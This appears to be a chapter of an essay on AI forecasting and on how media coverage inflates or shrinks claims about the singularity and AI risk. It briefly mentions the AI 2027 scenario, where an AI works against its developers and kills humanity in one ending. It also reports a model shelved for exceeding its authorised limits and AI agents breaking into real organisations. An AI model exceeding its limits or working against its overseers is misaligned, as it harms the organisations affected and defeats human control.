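Forecasters have also been much too slow, particularly about AI benchmarks. By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions from its 2022 tournament. Four of them concerned tests of AI. MATH consists of competition problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts. The fourth was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, whose standard AI systems reached in July 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

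| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same advances in language models lay behind all four results, so it is fairer to say that the superforecasters and the experts made one large mistake than four. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a one-in-32,000 chance of all four happening.

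The tournament's forecasters also overestimated progress in some technologies, so the results don't support a general rule that forecasters underestimate it. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 32 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

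Later AI forecasts had mixed results. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed. But the section had only 15 problems. The best earlier models had solved one each and three between them, and GPT-5.2 solved five. That was a large gain for a single model, but only two problems more than the earlier models' combined total.

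The panel's forecast for METR's time horizon also looked slow within weeks. In spring 2026 the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of the year, and a model had reached 3.1 hours by 8 May. By contrast, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that people who had forecast 2025 were about right on benchmarks, though they underestimated revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI.

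### From a benchmark to a singularity date

People who expect an early singularity often treat these misses as confirmation. The misses do support their view, and Bayes's rule gives a rough idea of how much. Suppose that people who expected a singularity by 2040 had given the benchmark results a 25% chance and everyone else had given them 10%, close to the averages in the table. The likelihood ratio is then 2.5, and someone who began with a 10% probability of a singularity by 2040 should raise it to about 22%. That change is large enough that a forecaster who made none after 2025 would have been stubborn, but the odds are still more than three to one against a singularity by 2040.

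The ratio is modest because an AI that solves olympiad problems may still be poor at AI research, and even one that does it well might not set off Good's feedback loop. According to 80,000 Hours, the researchers in the 2023 survey gave about a 50% chance of an intelligence explosion once machines could do every task. Combined with the newest survey, that implies roughly a 25% chance that such machines will exist by 2042 and that an explosion will follow at some point.

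The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study that asked more directly about a later step, the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six from 2018 to 2024. AI experts said 20% and superforecasters 8%. When the superforecasters assumed that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, a much more impressive feat than any olympiad medal, their estimate rose only to 18%. Given their record, they may be underestimating the pace of AI progress again. But they evidently don't think that outperforming human researchers would guarantee runaway progress.

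The Forecasting Research Institute compared its tournament participants' accuracy on questions with known answers with their estimates of long-term risks, including AI. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were about as alarmed as the least accurate. Asking the forecasters who did best on the benchmarks may therefore not help to narrow down when the singularity will come.

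## How claims grow between the source and the public

Most people learn of a forecast from a news story rather than the original. The reporter may have based the story on a press release, an interview or another outlet's story, and each person who rewrites the claim can change it. The changes are usually small. An editor may cut a condition, or swap a technical term for a familiar one, thinking this makes the sentence clearer.

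### Six changes that inflate a claim

The original claims below paraphrase real ones. The inflated versions are invented, apart from the last, which shortens a real headline.

| Change | Original claim | Inflated version |
|---|---|---|
| A range becomes a date | Vinge would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030 | "Superhuman AI due in 2030" |
| A modal date is read as the median | 2027 is the single most likely year, but the even-odds date is later | "Forecasters expect it by 2027" |
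| A condition is dropped | AI has an even chance of taking over programming by 2028 if development goes as fast as is technically feasible | "Even odds that AI takes over programming by 2028" |
| "Could" becomes "will" | An AI with the wrong goals could move against people as early as 2030 | "AI will turn on us in 2030" |
| A narrow definition becomes a broad one | An AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI coding tools | "AI matches human intelligence" |
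| A scenario becomes a finding | Among many imaginable aliens, some might attack | "Aliens may destroy humanity, say scientists" |

Several small changes to a claim can add up to a large one, even if nobody makes up a figure. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that investment in AI keeps growing. If it does, she gives a 50% chance that AI automates programming by 2032, and if that happens, a 40% chance that an intelligence explosion follows. She sees no other route to an explosion, so she gives it an overall chance of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 12%. A press officer leaves out the condition about investment and writes that AI has a 50% chance of automating programming by 2032. A reporter calls automated programming "the singularity", and a headline writer drops the number. The public reads "AI singularity by 2032", although the researcher gave an intelligence explosion a 12% chance.

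### Exaggeration in press releases

Scientists often blame journalists for exaggerating research. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) tried to find out where the exaggeration begins. They compared 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, with the journal articles behind them and 668 related news stories. They counted a press release or story as exaggerated if it went beyond the journal article by giving readers more direct advice, making a stronger claim about cause and effect, or applying animal research to people.

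One scale for claims about cause starts with findings such as "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates". The next levels are "linked to", "might increase", "can increase" and finally "increases". A writer can turn an association into a claim of cause by changing a verb.

| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases with it | News stories with it, after an exaggerated release | News stories with it, after an accurate release |
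|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause and effect | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| From animals to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Going by the counts of news stories, roughly 70% to 85% of the exaggerated ones followed a press release that was already exaggerated. Journalists added the exaggeration in the rest. The true rates of exaggeration may be higher, because Sumner and colleagues judged claims against the journal articles, which can also be exaggerated.

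The study's own findings could also be exaggerated. Its odds ratio for claims about people based on animal research is 56, which a careless reporter could misreport as news stories being "56 times as likely" to exaggerate after an exaggerated release. They were about nine times as likely, at 86% after exaggerated releases and 10% after others. An odds ratio compares odds, which here are about 6 to 1 and 1 to 9.

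Sumner and colleagues found little sign that press officers get more coverage by exaggerating. For each kind of exaggeration, exaggerated releases were seven percentage points more likely than accurate ones to get at least one news story, a difference that chance could explain. The sample was too small to rule out a real advantage of up to about 20 points. Caveats didn't seem to reduce coverage either. Releases that warned readers about inferring cause and effect got coverage 69% of the time, compared with 51% for those without a warning, though few releases had one.

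Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with British university press releases from 2014 and 2015 and again found a link between exaggerated releases and exaggerated news. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, found a similar pattern in press releases from leading journals. All of this evidence is observational. The press officer and the reporter could each be exaggerating because the topic is dramatic, in which case correcting the press release would change little.

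In a randomised trial published in 2019, several of the same researchers then edited real press releases before nine press offices sent them out. News headlines matched the evidence somewhat more often when the researchers had aligned the release with it, and the amount of coverage did not fall. The effect was small across all the releases they had tried to change, partly because press offices did not always accept the edits. The trial is the best evidence that careful press releases lead to more careful reporting.

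Those percentages describe health news. AI forecasts often reach reporters through a website or social media post rather than a press office. The forecasters then write their own headline, and *AI 2027* shows how much that can matter.

### What *AI 2027* claimed

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about how AI could overtake people. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland has one of the best records in competitive forecasting. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to speed up its own research. By early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI, and by January 2027 three times as fast. AI passes human level in mid-2027 and is superintelligent by early 2028.

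OpenBrain's researchers find signs that one of their systems, Agent-4, is working against them, and somebody leaks their memo to the press. The story then has two endings. In one, the company slows down and people stay in control. In the other, the company races on and the AI kills everyone in 2030.

Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario in *AI 2027* one of many possible futures and compare their task to predicting how a third world war would go if it started in 2027. They also write that progress during 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than in the story. Readers tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, but every extra detail makes it less likely to come true as written. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland acknowledged this trade-off and said that specific hypotheses are worth working through even when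 each is unlikely.

The year in the title was Kokotajlo's median date for AGI (an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks) when he began the first draft in January 2024, not a confident forecast by the whole team. By publication, his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the story to make it more readable, explained the title on the day it came out, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He wrote that the team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five of the futures the team considered plausible would go more slowly.

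Readers of Alexander's post had the right idea, but most people saw only the title. The scenario's home page introduced the story as "our best guess", and the authors put their longer medians in a footnote. They didn't add a sentence about the medians to the page itself until November 2025. As with the university press releases, some of the exaggeration began at the source.

### The delayed doomsday

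At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model with later dates. The Guardian reported this on 6 January 2026 under the headline *Leading AI Expert Delays Timeline for Its Possible Destruction of Humanity* (2026). According to the article, the team now expected AI to write code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027 and had set 2034 as the horizon for superintelligence.

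In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland sorted the errors he saw in this and similar articles:

| Error | Outlets he lists |
|---|---|
| Implying that the team had been confident about 2027 | The Guardian, Inc, the Daily Mirror |
| Comparing the old modal date with a new figure of a different kind | The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post, the Daily Mirror |
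| Treating Lifland's forecast as Kokotajlo's | The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post, the Daily Mirror |

The second and third errors made the change look much bigger than it was. The apparent seven-year delay came from comparing 2027, Kokotajlo's most likely year, with 2034, the result of running the new model with Lifland's middle estimates. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's had moved from 2031 to January 2035. The comparison is not exact, because AGI comes somewhat before superintelligence, but neither man had put his date back by anything like seven years.

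Lifland had a stake in the dispute, and he was a little harsh on the Guardian. Its article did call 2027 a "most likely" guess, and it quoted Kokotajlo saying that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 when they published. Lifland also accepted part of the blame. The AI Futures Project had not displayed its old medians or its new modal date prominently, and its website showed Lifland's settings by default, though labelled as his. The team has since changed the default to Kokotajlo's.

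Readers often don't reach the caveats. The Irish Examiner reprinted the Guardian's story under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, and people without a subscription could read only the headline and the opening. Those mentioned the destruction of humanity and the delay, but the words "most likely" came further down.

Inc reported that Kokotajlo had predicted the world would end in April 2027, according to a reposted copy of its article, *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026). But humanity does not die out in 2027 in either ending of his scenario, *AI 2027*. Inc presented a forecast of the most likely date for advanced AI as a deadline for extinction, and one of two endings as a prediction.

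The story changed again as it spread. The Guardian had written that, in one ending, AI kills all humans by "mid-2030". In Romania, Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* moved this to the middle of the 2030s, about five years later, and the Irish trade site TechCentral.ie made the same mistake. In Croatia, Bug.hr's *Predviđao je da će AI uništiti čovječanstvo do 2027* said in its headline that Kokotajlo had predicted the destruction of humanity by 2027 and had now changed his mind. In Bulgaria, a short item on Dnes.bg, *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага*, announced that AI's destruction of humanity had been postponed, which implies that it will still happen.

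### Earlier dates again, and a grade for the scenario

Three months later the forecasts moved back towards the present. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concerns a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. Kokotajlo's median for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI moved about a year and a half earlier as well:

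| Median date for AGI | April 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | December 2030 | about mid-2029 |
| Lifland | 2031 | January 2035 | about mid-2033 |

They gave specific reasons. METR had revised its measure of how long a task AI can finish, and several new models had continued the fast trend of recent years. So the two men shortened their estimate of the measure's doubling time from five and a half months to about four. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower his requirement for an Automated Coder. He had thought it would have to complete tasks that take people three years, with 80% success, and he cut this to one year. This last change is a judgement, and it accounts for some of the shift. Someone who had read only the January headlines would have thought that AI was slowing down, when it had progressed faster than the forecasters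 expected.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) brought the team's dates slightly further forward. The team now used three methods, based respectively on METR's time horizons, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, which made the team somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they concede that they may have unconsciously favoured results they already believed.

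In its August forecasts, AI Futures Project also now assumes that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company slowing it down. This condition matters because OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work for safety reasons in 2026, but reporters are likely to leave it out.

*AI 2027* made numerical predictions, so its team, the AI Futures Project, could check them. In February 2026, the team's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that reality was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so events that fill thirteen months of the story would take twenty. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best system reached 74.5%. The scenario slightly underestimated OpenAI's annual revenue, at $18 billion instead of about $20 billion. Most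 of its descriptive predictions were on schedule.

By August the team put the pace at 70% to 90%. Some of that increase may come from a change in scoring, because they had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the very inaccurate one about software bugs. They also recorded new misses. In the story, China's government merges its AI companies into one national project in mid-2026, but this had not happened. Results from the survey they use to measure public attention to AI had also barely changed.

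Even on the lower estimate, this is a good record for such a specific forecast, though the people judging it want their scenario to do well. The record also covers only the easier part of the forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues based the story up to 2026 mostly on extending existing trends, and they warned that their uncertainty grows substantially after that, when AI begins to transform AI research. Being roughly right about revenue in 2025 is weak evidence about an intelligence explosion in 2027. The headlines "AI doomsday forecast 75% accurate" and "AI doomsday forecast wrong again" could therefore both mislead readers.

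### Aliens who object to greenhouse gases

In 2011 Seth Baum, Jacob Haqq-Misra and Shawn Domagal-Goldman published a paper on whether contact with extraterrestrials would benefit or harm humanity. They complained that most writers on the subject assume a single scenario, which reflects the writer's hopes or fears, so they collected many scenarios and sorted them into beneficial, neutral and harmful. In one harmful scenario, aliens who care about the good of the whole galaxy notice that greenhouse gases are changing Earth's atmosphere, conclude that humanity is expanding destructively, and attack it before it can spread.

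The Guardian's headline that August was "Aliens may destroy humanity to protect other civilisations, say scientists". This was narrowly accurate, since the three researchers did think it possible, but it left out the scenarios with friendly or indifferent aliens. The article also originally described the paper as a report for NASA, which gave a thought experiment the agency's authority. Domagal-Goldman worked at NASA, but the agency had not asked for the paper, and he had to explain publicly that it was not NASA's view. A list of possibilities is useful for planning, but it gives no evidence about which of them is likely.

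### The chatbots of Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Agents posted and replied to one another, and people were only supposed to watch. Within days, some agents were discussing their own consciousness and inventing a religion, and Elon Musk called it the "very early stages of the singularity".

The security company Wiz then found the site's database open to anyone. It listed about 1.5 million registered agents, which belonged to only about 17,000 people. The site had no reliable way to check whether an AI or a person had written a post. Many of the posts probably came from AI agents, but people had set those agents up and could tell them what to write, so a striking post was not evidence of what the agents would do by themselves.

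Even if no humans had interfered, the posts would have been poor evidence for a singularity. Language models learn from text that includes much science fiction about machines becoming conscious, so they can produce such conversations whether or not an intelligence explosion has begun. Moltbook did raise a more ordinary concern, because many people had given their agents access to email and files and then let them read messages from strangers.

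### The UAP files and *Disclosure Day*

In February 2026 Barack Obama told a podcast host that aliens are "real", but that he hadn't seen them. After the remark made headlines, he explained that he meant the universe is so vast that life probably exists somewhere in it, and that he had seen no evidence of contact while he was president. His guess about life on distant planets had sounded like an admission of government secrets. Later that month President Trump told federal agencies to begin releasing their files on UAP and extraterrestrial life.

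The government's release of UAP files came in the same year as *Disclosure Day*, Steven Spielberg's film about people learning that they are not alone. Publishing a UAP file does not identify what a witness or a sensor recorded, though the word "disclosure" suggests that the government is admitting something. The Pentagon office that investigates UAP reported in 2024 that its review of government inquiries since 1945 had found no evidence that any sighting was of extraterrestrial technology. A newly released file would change that conclusion only if it came with evidence that ordinary causes could not easily produce, such as material that independent laboratories could test.

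### How claims shrink

The same chain of rewriting can also remove a risk from the coverage. The Guardian noted that the new forecast from Kokotajlo's team "does not contain a guess" for when AI may destroy humanity. Bug.hr put this under a subheading that translates as "AI destruction is no longer predicted", and Antena 3 told Romanians that AI would no longer destroy the world any time soon. But the team had not withdrawn anything, and in January it still held that AGI and superintelligence would eventually arrive and might arrive soon.

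If 2027 ends without an intelligence explosion, many people will say this disproves the danger. How much a missed date counts against a forecast depends on how much probability the forecaster gave it. In the invented forecast used earlier to explain median dates, the event has a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2031 and an 80% chance by 2100. If 2031 passes without it, the chance by 2100 drops only to 60 ÷ 80, or 75%, and the median date moves from about 2044 to about 2057. The same miss would count much more against a forecaster who had been 99% sure the event would happen by then.

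Writers can also inflate an expert's doubt about one method into doubt about the whole subject. In Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, but says that anybody who gives such a figure "is really just making a wild guess". An editor could turn this into "AI pioneer admits doomsday risk is guesswork", and many readers would conclude that he had stopped worrying. But Hinton doubts the precision of the number, and the actual risk could be larger or smaller than his guess. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, agrees that any figure is a wild guess but is far less worried than Hinton, and thinks catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

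The probabilities of "doom" that Axios collected, which run up to Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99%, don't all refer to the same event. Some people use the word for human extinction, and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. A writer can quote an estimate based on the broader meaning to make extinction sound likely, or quote a low estimate of extinction as if it covered every catastrophe.

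The August update from the AI Futures Project would be just as easy to misuse. It says that forecasting from METR's time horizons has "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows how long a task an AI must handle before it can replace programmers. Quoted alone, that sounds as if the project had disowned its forecast. In context, it explains why the project added two other methods, which gave much the same dates.

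## Who gains from hype and who gains from dismissal

Interests can distort what the public hears even when every speaker is honest, because they affect who speaks, whom reporters quote and which projects get money. People often ask who profits from an alarming or soothing claim, which is sensible, but the question tends to make them look for liars.

Suppose that 1,000 researchers give honest estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe: 100 say 50%, 800 say 5% and 100 say 0.1%. A television producer who wants a lively argument invites one guest from the highest group and one from the lowest. Viewers hear 50% and 0.1%, but not the 5% that most of the researchers gave.

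The opinions of staff at a company that plans to build superintelligence reflect who chooses to join and stay, as well as what they learn there. Someone who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy is unlikely to join, and someone who thinks nobody can build it safely is likely to leave.

### Hype that begins with researchers

In *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024), Savannah Thais of Columbia University traces much AI hype to researchers. She describes a "novelty trap" in which money for AI is plentiful but investors want results quickly. Researchers therefore gain by exaggerating how new their work is and how fast it is moving, and by saying less about whether it is safe and reliable. Private investment in AI was 18 times as high in 2022 as in 2013, which raised the rewards for exaggeration.

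Some developers cheat, as the Chinese company Baidu did on the image-recognition test ImageNet to get better figures for its marketing. More often, researchers describe a real result too loosely. For example, a model scores well on a multiple-choice exam, and its developers write that it understands language.

Thais also discusses self-driving cars. Elon Musk called the problem almost solved in 2015, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in 2017 that the industry could achieve it "right now". Both were years too early. But Thais then wrote that companies had tested only a handful of prototypes on public roads, although Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco. People who spend years correcting exaggerations can overlook a technology that has started to work.

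### The charge that warnings advertise the product

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's boasts about its technology and presents them as threats. Belshaw relays an example from the writer Cory Doctorow in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. In the example, Mark Zuckerberg tells investors that Meta is developing technology that is amazingly good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta has a "mind-control ray" repeats the sales pitch disapprovingly, without asking whether the technology works. Vice's *cyber big tech wants you to think ai will kill us all* features Vinsel in a discussion of how the idea applies to AI doom.

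In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that when insiders say their products could wipe out humanity, they mean that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the milder claim that a warning can also serve as a sales pitch.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna think that people who fear AI and people who promote it hold the same mistaken beliefs. Their book *The AI Con*, quoted in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026), calls the two groups "two sides of the same coin". In their view, both groups believe that AI development is inevitable, will produce powerful and autonomous machines, and will turn out well if people handle it properly. Many executives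 do talk like this, but the description doesn't fit Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, or anyone else who campaigns for a ban, which would be pointless if development were inevitable.

In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Gary Marcus argues that people who wanted to slow AI down sped it up by insisting that AGI was near. He doesn't question their motives, but he writes that they gave the companies "essentially free publicity" and helped persuade the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. He thinks this may partly explain why Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, was so aggressive when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, resisted military uses such as mass surveillance. His account is plausible, but he doesn't try to separate the investment attracted by warnings from the investment attracted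 by sales of the products.

Evidence that warnings helped the companies doesn't show why people gave those warnings or whether the warnings are right. A warning can bring a company money without anyone intending it to, and one meant as advertising can still be accurate.

The history counts against the idea that AI companies invented the warning about AI. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) answers the writer Ted Chiang, who had treated fear of AI as a product of Silicon Valley. It points out that Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed the theory, and that Chalmers and Stephen Hawking endorsed it before technology tycoons did. Even earlier, I. J. Good's 1965 paper included the condition that an ultraintelligent machine be docile. Companies may still find the warning useful now.

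Critics have better evidence about the quality of the arguments. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. A considerable share linked the loss of control to machines acquiring consciousness or similar mental states, which Good's mechanism doesn't require. But they searched for papers in September 2024, before the incidents of 2026, and left out the blogs, books and commentaries that dominate the debate.

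### Costly acts in 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was "not a marketing stunt". Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he left after four months, two months before he would have received his first Anthropic shares.

He had given up his share of any money his warning might make for Anthropic, but he still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that he called them "blood money" in November but kept them, saying he liked money. After people ridiculed him, he promised to donate their full value to AI safety organisations.

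Others in the industry acted on safety concerns. The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that in late July more than 1,000 technology workers, including Amodei, asked Washington to support a coordinated slowdown in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI halted some training for two weeks. In September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. Anthropic announced in August that it had halted external cyber evaluations.

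| Act | What it cost | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Coxon resigned | His Anthropic shares | Attention and a new career |
| Staff signed the July letter | Very little | A coordinated slowdown would also bind rivals |
| OpenAI paused training | Two weeks of work on its newest models | Fear of lawsuits and regulation after the Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of the new model | A model that exceeds its limits could harm customers |
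| Anthropic halted evaluations | Delay in testing its models | Its models had broken into real organisations |

Coxon's resignation is the best evidence of sincere fear of extinction, because the companies had ordinary commercial reasons to be careful. OpenAI also delayed only briefly, releasing GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Still, a company that only wanted to sound dangerous would have had little reason to stop training or withhold a product.

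Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that warnings about AI risk would be terrible marketing, because they encourage politicians to pause data centres and could hurt AI companies' plans to sell shares. It adds that whistleblowers can gain podcast appearances, book deals and jobs, though this doesn't invalidate what they say.

The share sales don't settle the matter. Sam Altman said OpenAI should not go public in 2026, citing safety concerns, but Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) notes that the company may have planned the delay anyway. Anthropic went ahead in November with the largest flotation ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The warnings evidently didn't stop the sale, but nobody knows what the price would have been without them.

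Anthropic also declined to make some sacrifices for safety. In February it dropped a pledge to stop developing models if it could not control their risks, arguing that less careful rivals would take over. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that safety work got about 6% of the company's research computing power in a sample week in July. Anthropic also released a new Opus model ten days after Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. Greed would explain these choices, but so would a sincere belief that a worse company would otherwise win, which is how Coxon explains his former colleagues' behaviour.

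Even if researchers proved they were sincere, they could still be wrong. Suppose that researchers like Coxon would sincerely come to fear extinction 60% of the time if the danger were real, and 30% of the time if it were not, because they work among people who talk about it constantly. Their sincere fear then has a likelihood ratio of 2, so someone who gave the danger a 10% chance should raise that to about 18%. If Coxon had given up ten times as much money, we could be more certain of his sincerity, but the ratio still could not have risen above 2.

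### How people received Coxon's warning

Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what people there believe. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes him as personally putting the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". He added that present models posed a low risk and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

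The summary above the Korea Times article says that Anthropic estimates the risk at more than 10%, although the article itself attributes the estimate to Hubinger. Readers could also easily combine his probability with Coxon's date and conclude that there is a 10% chance of extinction by 2030. Neither man said this. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade but gave no probability, and Hubinger's ten-year period runs to 2036.

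Coxon also distinguished between present and future systems in his interviews. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he told CNN there was "no risk of extinction" right now, but told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. A broadcaster could make him sound reassuring or alarming by quoting only one of these remarks.

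On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", and the presenter answered, "Wow. Oh my god." Prospect magazine describes the exchange and complains that journalists hardly asked why the people who build AI should know best. In the same article, Bender objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", with insiders treated as authorities and critics ignored or confined to a "sceptics box".

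The objection is largely fair. Hinton's remark sounded like confirmation by a Nobel laureate, but he has called his estimate a wild guess and has put his worry down partly to being "mildly depressed". Two people who rely on the same arguments also don't provide independent evidence. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that detailed knowledge of current AI can't establish what a hypothetical AGI would be like, and that much of the disagreement is about how technology changes over the long run. Historians and economists have studied that question more than most engineers have.

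Builders know some things that outsiders don't, such as how unreleased models behave and what their colleagues say in private. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts Coxon as a witness to what people at the two companies think, but treats some of his other claims as speculation or outside his expertise. Marcus also defends him against people who called him an entry-level employee or, without real evidence, a Democratic operative. Even if Coxon had been either, it would have no bearing on whether an intelligence explosion is possible.

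Questioning someone's authority also doesn't rebut evidence that doesn't depend on it. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* bases its case mainly on the summer's break-ins, which companies and outside investigators documented. That evidence supports concern about control. The article stretches it by quoting the researcher Ajeya Cotra's feeling that the Hugging Face incident was "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, since nobody has a way to measure how close an incident comes to one.

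### The interest in calling a risk speculative

Companies can also gain by persuading people that a danger is unproven. In the 1950s the tobacco industry began to argue that the science linking smoking to cancer was unsettled, so governments should not regulate cigarettes. Other industries later used the same strategy on acid rain and global warming. ExxonMobil's scientists confirmed the science of climate change while the company publicly cast doubt on it.

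In 2018 Seth Baum, who co-wrote the catalogue of friendly and hostile aliens, asked whether scepticism about superintelligence could be used as a political tool. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims at understanding, from politicised scepticism, which serves another goal, such as avoiding regulation. He found only hints of politicised scepticism. Nobody was paying for advertising campaigns to promote it, and only two of 45 AGI projects in a survey dismissed the risks.

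Baum thought that academics had a motive too. Britain's Science Research Council slashed its AI funding after a critical report in 1973, and researchers learned that they could lose their grants by making grand promises. Some may therefore play down superintelligence to protect their field. Baum also foresaw that companies might express concern to look responsible and escape regulation, much as polluters advertise their green credentials.

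He expected politicised scepticism about AI to be unusually effective because the people who know the technology best are also building it. Scientists outside the tobacco industry could study smoking, but with AI it is as if experts on tobacco crops had to decide whether cigarettes cause cancer. Prospect's objection to trusting the builders' warnings therefore applies equally to their reassurances.

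The comparison with tobacco has a limit. The tobacco industry cast doubt on data that researchers had collected by counting lung cancers among smokers. A person who doubts that superintelligence will cause a disaster isn't denying any observation, because there are no such disasters to count. The comparison would fit much better if a company denied a documented break-in by its own AI agents.

Some people who dismiss the danger have money at stake. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who called some of those who warn about AI "self-interested opportunists" hoping for rules that would keep out new competitors. That may be true of some executives, but Andreessen invests in AI companies and would lose from strict regulation. Huang, who called talk of the singularity "made up", built his fortune on Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips during a long pause in training. Officials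 who have promised growth or a lead over China have a similar reason to call the risk speculative. Critics of hype also have interests. For example, Bender and colleagues put their own book first on their reading list.

Anthropic's share prospectus can tempt readers both to hype AI risk and to dismiss it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and quotes an expert on share offerings who says long lists of risks are common. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* adds that companies have to disclose such risks. But this requirement doesn't explain why risks filled about 31% of the main text that Wang and Soni examined, compared with 14% of SpaceX's.

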